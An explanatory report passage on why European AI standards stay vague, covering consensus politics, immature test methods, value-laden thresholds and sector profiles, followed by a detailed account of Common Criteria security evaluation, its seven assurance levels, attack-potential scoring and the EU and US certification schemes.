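Suppose a committee is discussing how much a career gap may affect a score. A software vendor proposes five points in a hundred, a trade union proposes one, and a national delegation wants no number because its own law covers the matter. All three can vote for "an appropriate limit" because each can interpret it differently, but any number would lose somebody's support. Time pressure gives committees another reason to choose vague wording. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, noted in 2024 that writing a standard from scratch can take a significant amount of time because many parties must reach consensus.

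A more suspicious version of this explanation is that industry keeps the text vague because vague rules are cheap to follow. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, describes the European bodies that write AI standards as heavily skewed towards the technology industry. The group later complained to the European Ombudsman. It wanted the experts' employers to be made public and consultants to disclose their clients.

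The European Commission replied that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts in a March 2025 questionnaire. An organisation for small businesses leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management and quality management. However, the Commission has no official figures, and the committee's internal platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. "Independent" may also cover consultants with clients in industry. Headcounts are also a poor measure of influence, because large companies can pay staff to attend meetings for years. The EU gives the European consumer association ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year for all its standards work, and the trade union confederation ETUC €366,000.

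The minutes are not public, so outsiders cannot use them to settle the question. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman treated this as an important unresolved issue. The Ombudsman's final decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration by the Commission. It concluded that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency. The decision concerns the Commission's conduct, so it neither confirms nor refutes the claim that companies have weakened particular clauses.

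Committees that work by consensus have agreed on very exact standards, such as the 210 by 297 millimetre size of A4 paper, so consensus alone cannot explain vagueness. Companies often want precision as well, because they then know when they have done enough. Consensus probably hinders precision most when the parties disagree about values or lack a trusted way to measure the thing in dispute, and AI standards often face both problems.

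### Test methods that are not ready

A standard test is useful only if two laboratories following the same instructions get about the same result. Bisconti and Galisai explain why this is difficult for AI. The same model can give different outputs for the same input. Engineers can remove much of this variation in a laboratory by fixing the random settings, hardware and software versions, but those conditions may not resemble a live service with many computers, changing loads and frequent updates. Benchmarks, the standard sets of test tasks, often reward a model for picking up superficial patterns, and a small change in the data can sharply reduce its performance.

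Random variation is manageable, though. Suppose the CV-screening system gives the same CV slightly different scores each time, with a standard deviation of two points. The difference between the scores of two matched CVs then has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points (2 × √2), so a laboratory cannot tell from a single comparison whether a career gap lowers the score by more than one point. If the laboratory scores both CVs 100 times and compares the averages, the standard deviation falls to about 0.28 points, and the laboratory can check the one-point limit with reasonable confidence. Bisconti and Galisai similarly propose defining reproducibility as the stability of a measured property rather than as identical outputs, and having laboratories report the variation they observe.

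Choosing the right test is harder. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) found that the EU had adopted only one international standard on robustness, part 1 of the ISO/IEC 24029 series, which is a general overview. They doubted that part 3, which contains tests and metrics, could be detailed enough for so many different uses. Part 3 also covers only neural networks.

In their view, a provider first has to decide which aspect of performance should remain stable and which disturbances the system has to withstand. The answers depend on the use, the data and the type of model. Images can be affected by noise, blur or bad weather, while text can contain typing errors, substituted words or an unusual style, and each of these needs its own test. Deliberate attacks are critical for a self-driving car but may not matter for a model that forecasts the spread of a virus. The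 existing standards do not include a method for choosing suitable tests from a description of the system.

Immature methods only partly explain why AI standards stay high-level. Testers already know how to swap letters in a CV or blur a photograph, but there is no agreement on which tests a given use requires, and a committee could work on that now. For manipulation and other harms that depend on a long interaction with the user, the methods are still weak, and a precise standard written today might fix a poor test in place for years.

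### Thresholds that depend on values

Even a perfect measurement does not show how much error is acceptable. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues illustrate this with an app said to detect melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. If two in every thousand users had melanoma, a program that always answered "no melanoma" would also be right 99.8% of the time while missing every case.

Any claim that a system is accurate enough depends on four choices: which metrics to use, how to balance them, which data to measure them on and where to set the threshold. Each involves a judgement about who should bear which errors. Plain accuracy, for example, gives a missed cancer the same weight as a false alarm.

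The AI Act leaves these choices to providers but requires them to list their metrics in the technical documentation, justify them and report accuracy for relevant groups of people. A planned standard, prEN 18229-2, is meant to explain how to select, measure and validate metrics. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to deal mainly with procedure and to leave the difficult choices to providers and, eventually, to the authorities. Their reasons are that European standards bodies usually avoid hard questions of value and that scientists do not agree on acceptable error rates across so many fields. The standard was unfinished when they made this forecast, so the final text could differ from what they expected.

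One threshold cannot suit every use, as Tamponi and colleagues illustrate by comparing a filter that selects harmless videos for children with a system that detects shoplifters. Two common metrics apply to both: precision, the share of selected items that are correct, and recall, the share of all correct items that the system selects. Suppose a standard required at least 99% precision. The numbers below are invented.

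| | Children's video filter | Shoplifter detector, cautious setting | Shoplifter detector, sensitive setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cases examined** | 10,000 videos, 9,000 of them harmless | 10,000 customers, 100 of them shoplifters | The same customers |
| **Selected** | 6,000 videos | 40 customers | 270 customers |
| **Correct** | 5,970 | 40 | 90 |
| **Precision** | 99.5% | 100% | 33% |
| **Recall** | 66% | 40% | 90% |
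| **Result** | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The threshold suits the video filter, because losing a third of the harmless videos is a minor loss for children compared with the benefit of keeping nearly all the harmful ones away from them. But for the shop, the same threshold rules out the setting that catches 90 shoplifters and permits the one that misses 60.

Whether the sensitive setting is better depends on what happens to the 180 innocent customers it flags. Most people would probably accept a guard glancing at a camera, but many would not accept a bag search. The shop and its customers may well disagree about this, and a better metric would not settle it.

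All this gives engineers on a committee good reason to hesitate before setting a threshold, but it doesn't justify having no threshold. Governments set speed limits and pollution limits, which also trade one group's interests against another's. If neither the law nor the standard contains a number, the provider, which profits from the product, still has to choose one. Such decisions are possible, though standards committees may lack the authority to make them.

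### Fast technical change

ISO/IEC 42001 took four years to develop, during which the AI developer in the example would have replaced its model about 16 times. If a committee specified a particular test in the first year, then by publication developers might have stopped building the kind of system the test was designed for, or attackers might have found a way around it. General wording stays relevant longer, so ISO and IEC do not have to revise the standard every time someone invents a new technique.

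This argument for staying high-level works better for tests than for limits on outcomes. A limit such as "A career gap must not change the score by more than one point" isn't tied to a particular technology. It would have made sense for the keyword filters of twenty years ago, and will still make sense when another kind of model replaces today's language models. Drafters can also put the parts that go out of date quickly in a separate document. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that standards could require regular renewal of the collections of simulated threats used in testing. Tamponi and colleagues propose a repository of tests and benchmarks that providers can add to. Either could change every few months while the standard stayed the same, though someone would have to pay for the upkeep and decide which contributions to accept.

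### The case for generality and the case against it

A firm can fit a general standard to its own product, and an auditor can apply the same clauses to a bank and a charity. General standards also avoid forcing everyone to use a method that turns out to be bad or giving firms a fixed target to game.

A company can game a metric without breaking any rules. Suppose a standard limited the effect of a career gap on an applicant's score to one point in 100, and 200 people applied for a job. If their scores were spread evenly over the whole scale, losing one point would move an applicant down about two places. The CV-screening firm could rescale the scores to lie between 70 and 75. The ranking would stay the same, but a four-point effect would shrink to 0.2 points and easily pass the test. A one-point loss would still be within the limit, but on the new scale it would move an applicant down about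 40 places, enough to take the best candidate out of the twenty CVs that recruiters typically open.

Other kinds of gaming are dishonest. In 2015, it became public that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an official emissions test and pollute less during it than on the road. An AI vendor could likewise train its system on published test cases, and might do so by accident if the cases are on the internet.

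General standards are easier to game than specific ones, because a firm that chooses its own test can choose one it expects to pass. Improving the specified test is therefore a better response to gaming than keeping the standard general. For example, a standard for CV-screening systems could measure how a career gap changes a candidate's rank as well as their score, and let the assessor write new CVs for every test. It could also combine several metrics, since a trick that improves one will often make another worse. These changes would make cheating harder, but not impossible.

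The main disadvantage of generality is that results are hard to compare, as they were for the hospital choosing between two ranking systems. Generality also shifts work to the people who use the standard. A large developer can employ specialists to decide what "appropriate" means, but a firm with 150 employees may have to buy advice or guess, so flexibility meant to help small firms may instead raise their costs. Authorities face a similar problem. Bisconti and Galisai warn that a harmonised standard that is vague about which clauses cover which legal requirements weakens the presumption of conformity and makes lawsuits more likely.

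On balance, the case for keeping standards general is convincing for management processes, such as how a firm organises its internal audits, because many arrangements can work equally well. It is much less convincing for tests of a property that affects people outside the firm, such as applicants, who do not benefit from the firm being free to choose a lenient test.

### Shared methods with pass marks for each sector

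The main proposed solution is to split the task between two kinds of document. A horizontal standard would define the methods, such as how to test a system on unfamiliar data and how to report the result. A sector profile, a shorter document for one field or use, would specify which tests apply and what result is good enough. Bisconti and Galisai recommend a version of this, as do Tamponi and colleagues. The Protection Profiles of the Common Criteria, which set security requirements for one category of product, follow a similar idea.

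Bisconti and Galisai give the example of a system that helps decide which patients need attention first. A clinical profile could require a minimum sensitivity (the share of ill people the system identifies) and a minimum specificity (the share of healthy people it clears). It would also state how common the illness is among the people tested, and require the system's confidence estimates to be reliable for different demographic groups. A profile for railways could use the same basic tests with different thresholds.

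The share of a detector's alarms that are real depends heavily on how common the illness is. Suppose a melanoma detector has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%. In a specialist clinic where one in ten suspicious moles is a melanoma, 100,000 examinations would produce 9,500 correct alarms and 9,000 false ones, so about half the alarms would be real. In an app for the general public where one mole in a thousand is a melanoma, 100,000 examinations would produce 95 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real, and the app could overwhelm clinics with healthy people. A profile for "healthcare" would therefore be too broad, and the clinic and the app would each need their own.

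One weakness of sector profiles is that sectors vary internally. Anyone writing a recruitment profile would have to decide whether hiring nurses and hiring office workers require different tests. Narrower profiles fit better, but someone has to write each one, and JTC 21 has been unable to finish even the general standards on time. Profiles also don't resolve the disagreement about values, though they move it to people who know the field. A committee of hospitals, patients and regulators is probably better placed than a general AI committee to decide how many missed cancers are acceptable.

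Medicine has a head start because it already has regulators and established ways of evaluating new technology. The amended AI Act may widen this lead. Its preamble includes a call for the Commission to request standards that combine the Act's requirements with those of existing product laws, such as those on medical devices. These standards could serve as the first sector profiles. Recruitment is not a regulated product in this sense, so the call does not cover the CV-screening firm, although its applicants arguably need a pass mark more than most people.

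Divided responsibility also creates a risk that a labour inspectorate and the AI authority will each assume the other has checked the ranking. Bisconti and Galisai therefore recommend joint training and cooperation between authorities. Where nobody yet knows the right threshold, they suggest releasing a system to a few users first and watching for signs of harm before expanding. That is sensible, but the first users bear the risk, and in recruitment the applicants among them would not have agreed to it.

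Neither group has tried its proposal on real products, so the case for this approach rests on argument and on experience in other fields. It still looks like the best one available, and it can start before there is agreement on every threshold. A recruitment profile could begin by requiring every vendor to run the same tests and publish the results, without a pass mark. In the earlier example, the CV-screening firm and its competitor would each have to report the test they failed, and a hospital could compare them immediately. After a few years, the committee would also know what results are achievable, which would make it easier to agree on a minimum.

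### NIST's zero drafts

In the United States, NIST is trying to improve an earlier stage of the process. Under a pilot project it announced in 2025, it collects public input on a topic, writes a preliminary text called a "zero draft", and offers it to standards bodies as a starting point. The first topics included documentation of datasets and models, and testing of AI systems. Standards bodies then take the draft through their normal procedures and may change or reject it.

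This could help with two of the causes. A committee should need less time if it begins with a complete text. People can also comment without joining a committee and attending its meetings for years, so a small firm or a group representing job applicants could take part more easily. NIST's experience in measurement should also be useful where the test methods are weak.

Zero drafts do less to set thresholds. NIST's 2025 outline for a testing standard covered how to plan, run and document tests, but did not propose pass marks for particular uses. The drafts also have no legal effect comparable to the presumption of conformity, so NIST can publish an imperfect text and revise it with little harm, whereas a mistake in a harmonised standard could protect bad products until the Commission withdrew the reference. The two approaches are compatible, since a zero draft could supply the shared methods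 and sector committees could then add the thresholds, but committee members would still have to agree on those thresholds.

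## How Common Criteria evaluation and its seven levels work

The Common Criteria already use one assessment method for products with different requirements, much as Bisconti and Galisai propose for AI. A vendor or a group of buyers picks the security requirements that suit a product from the standard's catalogue, and a laboratory follows a common procedure to check that the product meets them.

Suppose a company sells a USB drive that encrypts its owner's files. The owner unlocks the drive by typing a PIN on a keypad, and after ten wrong PINs the drive erases the encryption key. The company wants a certificate because government customers ask for one.

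### From the vendor's claim to the certificate

The vendor first decides which part of the product the laboratory will evaluate, called the Target of Evaluation. It could include the drive's chip, software and keypad but leave out the backup program that customers install on their computers. Persson (2024), in *Introduction to Common Criteria for developers, evaluators and certifiers*, advises vendors to be pragmatic about where they draw the boundary. It has to contain the security functions, but the laboratory needs access to everything inside it, such as source code.

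The vendor then writes the Security Target, which serves as the agreement with the laboratory about what to check. It describes:

- the product and the configurations that the evaluation covers
- the threats, such as a thief who wants to read the files
- the assumptions about the product's surroundings, for example that owners keep their PIN secret
- the security objectives and the detailed requirements that follow from them
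- how the product fulfils those requirements

The evaluation is valid only if its assumptions hold, so a certificate would give no assurance to an owner who writes the PIN on the casing.

Functional requirements describe what the product does, such as erasing the key after ten wrong PINs. Assurance requirements describe what the vendor has to supply, such as design documents, and what the laboratory has to do to check the product, such as repeating tests. According to Persson, the assurance requirements take most of the time and effort.

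The vendor can choose all these requirements itself or adopt a Protection Profile, a reusable set written for one category of product. Two encrypted drives that follow the same profile are much easier to compare than two whose vendors chose their own requirements.

The laboratory evaluates the Security Target first, because every later check depends on it. It then examines the design documents, the user guidance and how the vendor develops and delivers the product. It tests the security functions and tries to defeat them. Apart from the Security Target, the vendor's documents can have almost any format, and Persson recommends using existing documents. The laboratory also needs records that show people follow the procedures, such as visitor logs.

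The evaluators' handbook, Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), divides the checks into small steps called work units. For example, in its sample checklist for a visit to a vendor's site, the evaluators check whether the fence is high and strong enough to prevent easy intrusion and whether the vendor has listed every entrance. They find an unlisted emergency exit and note that nobody can open it from outside.

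The laboratory records its findings, verdicts and reasons in an evaluation technical report. The product passes only if it meets every assurance requirement. A certification body, often a government agency, then reviews the report. In the European Union's scheme, for example, the certification body must verify that the report is consistent with the evidence and that the laboratory applied the standards correctly.

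Under the methodology, national schemes decide how closely to supervise laboratories. A scheme may ask evaluators to present their findings, or it may repeat some of their work. Schemes also decide whether an evaluation can continue or must start again after the vendor fixes a problem. Certificates from two countries can therefore be based on the same work units but different amounts of supervision.

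### What the certificate means

A certificate for the USB drive at the fourth level, EAL4, would mean that a laboratory examined a particular version in particular configurations, found that it met its Security Target, and found no weakness that an attacker of a stated strength could exploit under the stated assumptions. It would also mean that a certification body reviewed the laboratory's work.

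The certificate would not cover the backup program, and it would not show that the vendor had claimed the right security functions. Applus Laboratories finished evaluating a Panda Security product for a Spanish certification in 2018, and the product passed every requirement of "EAL2+ALC_FLR.1". The report by the Centro Criptológico Nacional, the Spanish certification body, lists the Protection Profile as "None", so a buyer had to read the Security Target to find out what the vendor had claimed.

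A certified product can also have known weaknesses. Evaluators need not determine whether an attacker stronger than the claimed level could exploit a weakness, according to the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022). If evaluators find such a weakness, they can record it as a "residual vulnerability" and still pass the product.

Finally, the result can become outdated before the certificate is issued. The Swedish scheme therefore tells laboratories to search public vulnerability databases again if at least 30 days pass between the last search and the final version of the report.

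### The seven levels

Part 5 of the Common Criteria (2022) defines seven Evaluation Assurance Levels (EALs). Each is a package of assurance components, which are requirements of a particular strength. For example, AVA_VAN.3 is the third of five strengths of vulnerability analysis. EAL1 has 13 components and EAL7 has 26. The table summarises what each level adds to the one below.

| Level | Design evidence | Testing | Life-cycle control | Vulnerability analysis |
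|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EAL1** Functionally tested | Basic description of the interfaces | The laboratory tests the product against the description | Unique label for the version | Search of public sources, followed by attempts to break in |
| **EAL2** Structurally tested | Basic design and security architecture | The vendor supplies its test results, and the laboratory repeats a sample | Version-control system, secure delivery | The laboratory's own analysis of the design and guidance |
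| **EAL3** Methodically tested and checked | More complete interface description, architectural design | Tests cover all the security interfaces and the basic design | Limits on who may change the product, security at the development site, a defined life cycle | Nothing new |
| **EAL4** Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Complete interface description, modular design, source code of the security functions | Nothing new | More automation, problem tracking, well-defined development tools | Closer investigation of suspicious areas, stronger attackers |
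| **EAL5** Semiformally designed and tested | Semiformal descriptions, well-structured internals | Tests reach the individual modules | Version control of the development tools, implementation standards | Planned analysis of all the design evidence, stronger attackers |
| **EAL6** Semiformally verified design and tested | Formal model of selected security policies, minimally complex internals | More rigorous analysis of test coverage, ordered tests | Complete automation, evidence that site security is sufficient | More thorough analysis, stronger attackers |
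| **EAL7** Formally verified design and tested | Formal descriptions of the interfaces and high-level design | Tests reach the source code, and the laboratory confirms all the vendor's results | Measurable life cycle | Nothing new |

The steps between levels are uneven in ways the level number doesn't show. A buyer who mainly wants a more rigorous search for vulnerabilities gains little from choosing EAL3 over EAL2, because both use AVA_VAN.2. EAL4 adds a review of source code and assumes a stronger attacker than EAL3 does, but it adds no new testing components.

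The levels also balance assurance against cost. A laboratory can carry out an EAL1 evaluation without the developer's help. EAL2 needs some design information and test results, and suits older products whose complete development records are not readily available. EAL4 is the highest level likely to be economically feasible for an existing product line, since the vendor of an EAL5 product will probably have designed it to meet that level. In practice, EAL7 is limited to products with a narrow security function that experts can analyse mathematically.

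A vendor can strengthen a package by adding a component or replacing one with a stronger version, which explains the plus sign in the Spanish example. It can't remove a component and claim "EAL4 minus". ALC_FLR, the family of components on fixing flaws after release, is not part of any level, so even an EAL7 evaluation doesn't cover how the vendor handles reports of flaws unless the vendor adds one of these components.

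### Scope, depth and rigour

Higher levels increase the scope, depth and rigour of the examination. Scope is how much the examination covers. Version control, for example, covers the product's parts at EAL2, its source code at EAL3, problem reports at EAL4 and development tools at EAL5.

Depth is how detailed the vendor's testing must be. The vendor must test against the basic design at EAL3, the individual modules at EAL5 and the implementation at EAL7.

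Rigour is how strictly people have to describe and analyse the product. Informal descriptions use ordinary language with defined terms. Semiformal descriptions also restrict the structure of sentences or diagrams, which reduces ambiguity. Formal descriptions use mathematical notation and rules of inference, so experts can prove statements about the design.

The drive's security functions, such as erasing its key after ten wrong PINs, may stay the same at every level. At EAL1, the laboratory reads the guidance, enters ten wrong PINs and checks whether the drive still opens. At EAL4, it can also search the source code for a way to reset the count of wrong PINs. At EAL7, the vendor has to describe the interfaces and high-level design formally, and the laboratory confirms all of the vendor's test results. A competing drive that also logs failed attempts could have a lower level, because the level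 does not depend on the number of functions.

However, the higher levels also make some demands on how the vendor builds the product. Persson notes that EAL1 to EAL4 have no design requirements, but EAL5 requires well-structured internals and EAL6 requires minimal complexity. This makes the product easier to analyse and may also make it more secure.

### How evaluators score an attack

An evaluation cannot show that a product has no weakness that attackers with unlimited time and money could exploit, so the methodology measures attack potential, the effort an attack needs, by adding up points for five factors.

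| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| **Time** to find the weakness, develop the attack and carry it out | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a fortnight 2, a month 4; up to two, three, four, five or six months 7, 10, 13, 15 or 17 respectively; anything longer 19 |
| **Expertise** | Layperson 0, proficient person 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| **Knowledge of the product** | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
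| **Window of opportunity**, or access to the product | Unlimited or unnecessary 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| **Equipment** | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several kinds of bespoke equipment 9 |

"Restricted" knowledge is information that the vendor shares with other organisations under a confidentiality agreement, while only a few people have "critical" knowledge. Access is easy if the attack needs less than a day with the product and fewer than ten samples. If an attacker could never get enough access in the product's environment, evaluators treat the attack as impossible there and do not score it.

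The total determines which vulnerability-analysis components the product can still meet if the attack succeeds.

| Component | Used in | How the laboratory looks for weaknesses | Attacker the product must resist | A successful attack fails the product at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AVA_VAN.1** | EAL1 | Searches public sources | Basic | 9 points or fewer |
| **AVA_VAN.2** | EAL2, EAL3 | Also analyses the vendor's evidence, without a fixed structure | Basic | 9 points or fewer |
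| **AVA_VAN.3** | EAL4 | Follows up areas of concern in the evidence | Enhanced-Basic | 13 points or fewer |
| **AVA_VAN.4** | EAL5 | Examines all the design evidence by a method set in advance | Moderate | 19 points or fewer |
| **AVA_VAN.5** | EAL6, EAL7 | Examines it by an advanced version of that approach | High | 24 points or fewer |

An attack that needs 25 points or more is "beyond high" and does not fail the product at any level.

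Suppose the laboratory finds that it can recover the USB drive's key by measuring how much power the chip uses. An expert (6 points) needs three weeks (4) to develop the attack on drives bought for practice. The attack requires special measuring equipment (4) and a specification that the vendor gives only to partners under a confidentiality agreement (3). The attacker then needs the victim's drive for one afternoon (1).

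6 + 4 + 3 + 4 + 1 = 18

This is in the "Moderate" range of 14 to 19 points. The drive can still meet AVA_VAN.3 and pass at EAL4, even though the laboratory has read out its key. It would fail AVA_VAN.4, so it could not pass at EAL5.

A year later, somebody publishes a free program that recovers the key through the ordinary USB connection. A proficient person (3) can now do it in a few hours (0) with public information (0), a standard computer (0) and brief access to the drive (1). The score is 4, and the same drive would fail at every level. Under the methodology, freely distributed tools can reduce the expertise an attack needs, but a certificate's level does not change automatically when such a tool appears.

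The scoring also depends on judgement. If an evaluator decided that a proficient person could carry out the original attack and that the specification was effectively public, the total would drop from 18 to 12 and the drive would fail at EAL4. Evaluators may choose values between those in the table. The methodology describes its numbers as "not mathematically proven" and allows schemes to adjust them for particular technologies. According to the industry association GlobalPlatform (2026), evaluators use different tables and values for smart cards.

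Even the methodology's own example contains a small scoring error. In the 2022 text, an attacker with easy access to the terminal guesses a numerical password in about 42 hours, and the attack receives one point. It should receive two, because the tables give one point for taking more than a day and another for easy access. The error doesn't change the result in that example, but near a boundary a single point can decide whether a product passes.

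Adding up points for separate weaknesses can also be misleading, because one weakness may make another easier to exploit, so evaluators must consider attacks that combine several. For example, a product with five weaknesses that each need 20 points to exploit may not be safe from an attacker with 15.

### From the Orange Book to the 2022 revision

Security evaluations were graded before the Common Criteria existed. In 1983 the US Department of Defense published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book because of its cover. Its classes rose from D to A1 and combined security functions with assurance, so a product in a higher class generally needed both more functions and closer examination.

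France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom published ITSEC in the early 1990s. It graded assurance from E0 to E6, separately from functions, and let vendors choose which functions to claim. This made the criteria usable for many more kinds of product, but buyers could no longer infer a product's functions from its grade.

North American and European governments combined their criteria in the first version of the Common Criteria in 1996, and ISO and IEC adopted it as ISO/IEC 15408 in 1999. The Common Criteria kept ITSEC's separation of security functions from assurance and added Protection Profiles, which let groups of buyers specify functions again.

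The 2022 edition was the first major revision since 2017. It moved the predefined packages into a separate part and added a framework for writing specific evaluation activities. It also supported two approaches, which ISO/IEC (2022) call attack-based and specification-based evaluation. In an attack-based evaluation, the laboratory looks for weaknesses and judges how hard they are to exploit. In a specification-based evaluation, it runs checks that experts have written in advance for that type of product.

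Schemes stopped accepting most new evaluations under the older version after June 2024, but those that claim exact conformance to a Protection Profile can still begin until the end of 2026, according to a summary by atsec (2024), the laboratory where Persson works.

### Why the United States gave up the levels

The National Security Agency runs the US scheme, NIAP. NIAP stopped accepting EAL-based evaluations in 2013, according to the hardware vendor Black Box, and now evaluates products against Protection Profiles. NIST's glossary entry *Evaluation Assurance Level* gives the same change as the reason for retiring the term.

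Companies in the field describe three problems with the old system. Black Box notes that products with the same level could have different functional requirements, which made them very hard to compare. Forum Systems' *EAL Certification is Dead* adds that vendors typically had only a narrowly defined part of a product evaluated, then advertised a high level without mentioning that limit. The consultancy Corsec's *NIAP’s Targeted Assurance Protection Profiles* describes an "arms race" in which higher levels required more evidence, money and time.

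These companies sell products or services connected with certification, so they are not neutral, but their account fits how the levels work and partly matches the official one. NIAP's *Evaluating Commercial IT Products for National Security Systems* (2023) lists predictability, speed and lower cost among the benefits of using profiles. *Common Criteria Evaluation*, by the software vendor Keyfactor, notes that speed matters because a long evaluation can end with a certificate for an outdated version of the product.

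NIAP requires exact conformance. The Security Target must contain the profile's requirements, including those for any optional features the product has, and may not go beyond what the profile allows. For example, if the profile for encrypted drives requires key erasure, the vendor cannot leave it out, and the evaluation cannot cover an additional protection that the profile does not mention. The vendor also cannot add assurance components to get a higher grade.

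Buyers can then compare products because laboratories have checked the same requirements in the same way. However, buyers don't learn when a product exceeds the profile, and vendors have less reason to pay for deeper examinations. This is probably a good trade for common products with well-understood threats, but it suits unusual products less well because somebody has to write a suitable profile first.

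Exact conformance also does not determine which profile applies. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Management Advisory* (2025) describes how Ivanti had its Connect Secure product evaluated as a network device, although Ivanti markets it as a virtual private network (VPN), which lets people connect to an organisation's network remotely. The certificate therefore did not cover the product's main function. This was unusual, because laboratories had tested more than 97% of the VPN products on NIAP's list against a VPN profile.

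According to atsec, NIAP began in February 2025 to require that the chosen profile include the product's "core functionality", which it defines as the primary purpose for which the vendor markets the product. NIAP also agreed to show on its website which features laboratories had and had not tested. Under the rule, vendors must have the main function tested, but they can still leave secondary functions untested.

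### What other countries have to recognise

Repeating the evaluation in every country would be expensive for vendors, so the members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement accept one another's certificates, within limits. The DoD Office of Inspector General reports that the arrangement had 35 member countries in July 2025, and Cyprus joined that August, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events* (2025). Some members issue certificates and others, like Cyprus, only accept them.

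The current arrangement dates from 2014 and replaced one from 2000. As summarised in BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, it covers certificates based on a collaborative Protection Profile, which is one that an international group of experts has developed. For other products, it covers assurance components only up to EAL2, plus those for fixing flaws. (This BSI is the German cybersecurity authority, not the British certifier.)

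If the USB drive received an EAL4 certificate in Germany without a collaborative profile, the other members would have to recognise the evaluation only up to EAL2. The cap limits only what governments must accept, so a laboratory could still examine the product more deeply, and a foreign buyer could still read the report and trust the rest of it.

### "Substantial" and "high" in the European Union

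The EU's scheme, EUCC, uses a simpler scale with two levels, "substantial" and "high". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) ties these levels to the vulnerability analysis. AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 correspond to "substantial", and AVA_VAN.3 to AVA_VAN.5 to "high". An EAL2 or EAL3 package would therefore lead to "substantial", and EAL4 or above to "high". EUCC does not offer the Cybersecurity Act's "basic" level, and vendors may not assess themselves.

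The European Commission says that the five components contain the main factors for analysing vulnerabilities and allow an informed choice of assurance. Using them makes sense because buyers mostly want to know what kind of attacker a product can resist. Each component also depends on others, such as those for design documents, so the laboratory must have the necessary evidence before it can analyse vulnerabilities.

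However, "high" covers a wide range. A product with AVA_VAN.3 must resist attacks that need up to 13 points, while one with AVA_VAN.5 must resist attacks that need up to 24. The USB drive, whose key an expert could recover with 18 points, could be certified as "high" with AVA_VAN.3 but not with AVA_VAN.5. If a product carries the EUCC label, the label must also show the AVA_VAN level, which is worth checking before buying.

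The two strongest components are normally available only where Europe has agreed on detailed methods. Such methods exist for smart cards and similar devices, and for hardware with a protective "security box", such as payment terminals. A few Protection Profiles also qualify, and national authorities can approve exceptions. Results at the top of the scale depend heavily on the laboratory's skill, so this restriction should make them more comparable.

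EU law can also combine an EAL with a stronger vulnerability analysis than the level itself requires. For the device that protects a digital identity wallet's cryptographic keys, it refers to an EAL4 evaluation with an analysis comparable to AVA_VAN.5. EAL4 alone includes only AVA_VAN.3, so the device must withstand much stronger attackers than an ordinary EAL4 product, but it does not need all the formal design work of EAL6.

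EUCC certificates normally last at most five years, and the vendor must promise that the products it sells under a certificate are strictly identical to the certified one. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), a minor change is one that does not reduce the assurance, and the certification body can handle it without re-evaluating the security functions. A major change may reduce the assurance and should lead to a re-evaluation. Many minor changes can together count as a major one.

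The regulation lists repairing an exploitable weakness as an example of a major change. If the drive's vendor fixed the weakness that the free program uses, the repaired drive would need a re-evaluation before the certificate could cover it. The certification body could also have the unrepaired drive reassessed because the threats had changed, and would have to withdraw the certificate if the drive failed. Until the repaired drive was re-evaluated, a government customer might have to choose between a certified drive with a known weakness and a repaired one without a certificate.

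## What the Common Criteria record shows about assurance levels

A higher Evaluation Assurance Level means a laboratory examined the product more deeply, so buyers might expect fewer or less serious flaws. *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2022) states that if two products have the same necessary security features, the one with the higher level is more secure. This claim is partly testable because the lists of certified products and known vulnerabilities are public.

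### Matching certificates to known flaws

The largest test so far is by Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023), in *sec-certs*. They collected the records of 5,356 Common Criteria certificates, of which 1,631 were still valid, and compared them with the US National Vulnerability Database, which lists publicly reported flaws and the products they affect. The two lists have no common product number, so the researchers wrote a program to match them:

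1. It takes the vendor, product name and version from the certificate's record.
2. It looks in the vulnerability database for products with the same vendor and version.
3. It compares the names by counting the characters that would have to be added or deleted to turn one into the other, and accepts pairs that are similar enough.
4. It assigns all the flaws listed for the matched product to the certificate.

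The program found a match for only 684 certificates, or 13%. Two of the researchers checked the matches for 100 certificates and judged 89% of them correct. This check could reveal wrong matches but not missing ones.

There were 3,114 known flaws across 362 certificates, each of which had at least one. These were about 7% of all certificates but more than half of those with a match, so the low overall share is a poor measure of how secure certified products are. The most common types of flaw were similar to those in open-source software.

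About 41% of the flaws were public before the product received its certificate. Laboratories may have overlooked them, but the vendor may also have fixed them in the certified version, or they may have been in parts outside the evaluation. The public documents often don't show which of these happened.

### How flaws relate to the level

For each certificate, the researchers counted the flaws that became public while it was valid and averaged their severity scores. They then calculated rank correlations between both measures and the EAL, as well as individual assurance requirements. A correlation of −1 would mean that the measure always fell as the requirement became stricter, and 0 would mean no consistent trend.

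| Requirement | Correlation with number of flaws | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| EAL | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN) | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage (ATE_COV) | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Version control (ALC_CMC) | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| Interface description (ADV_FSP) | −0.06 | −0.24 |
| Fixing flaws after release (ALC_FLR) | +0.06 | +0.14 |

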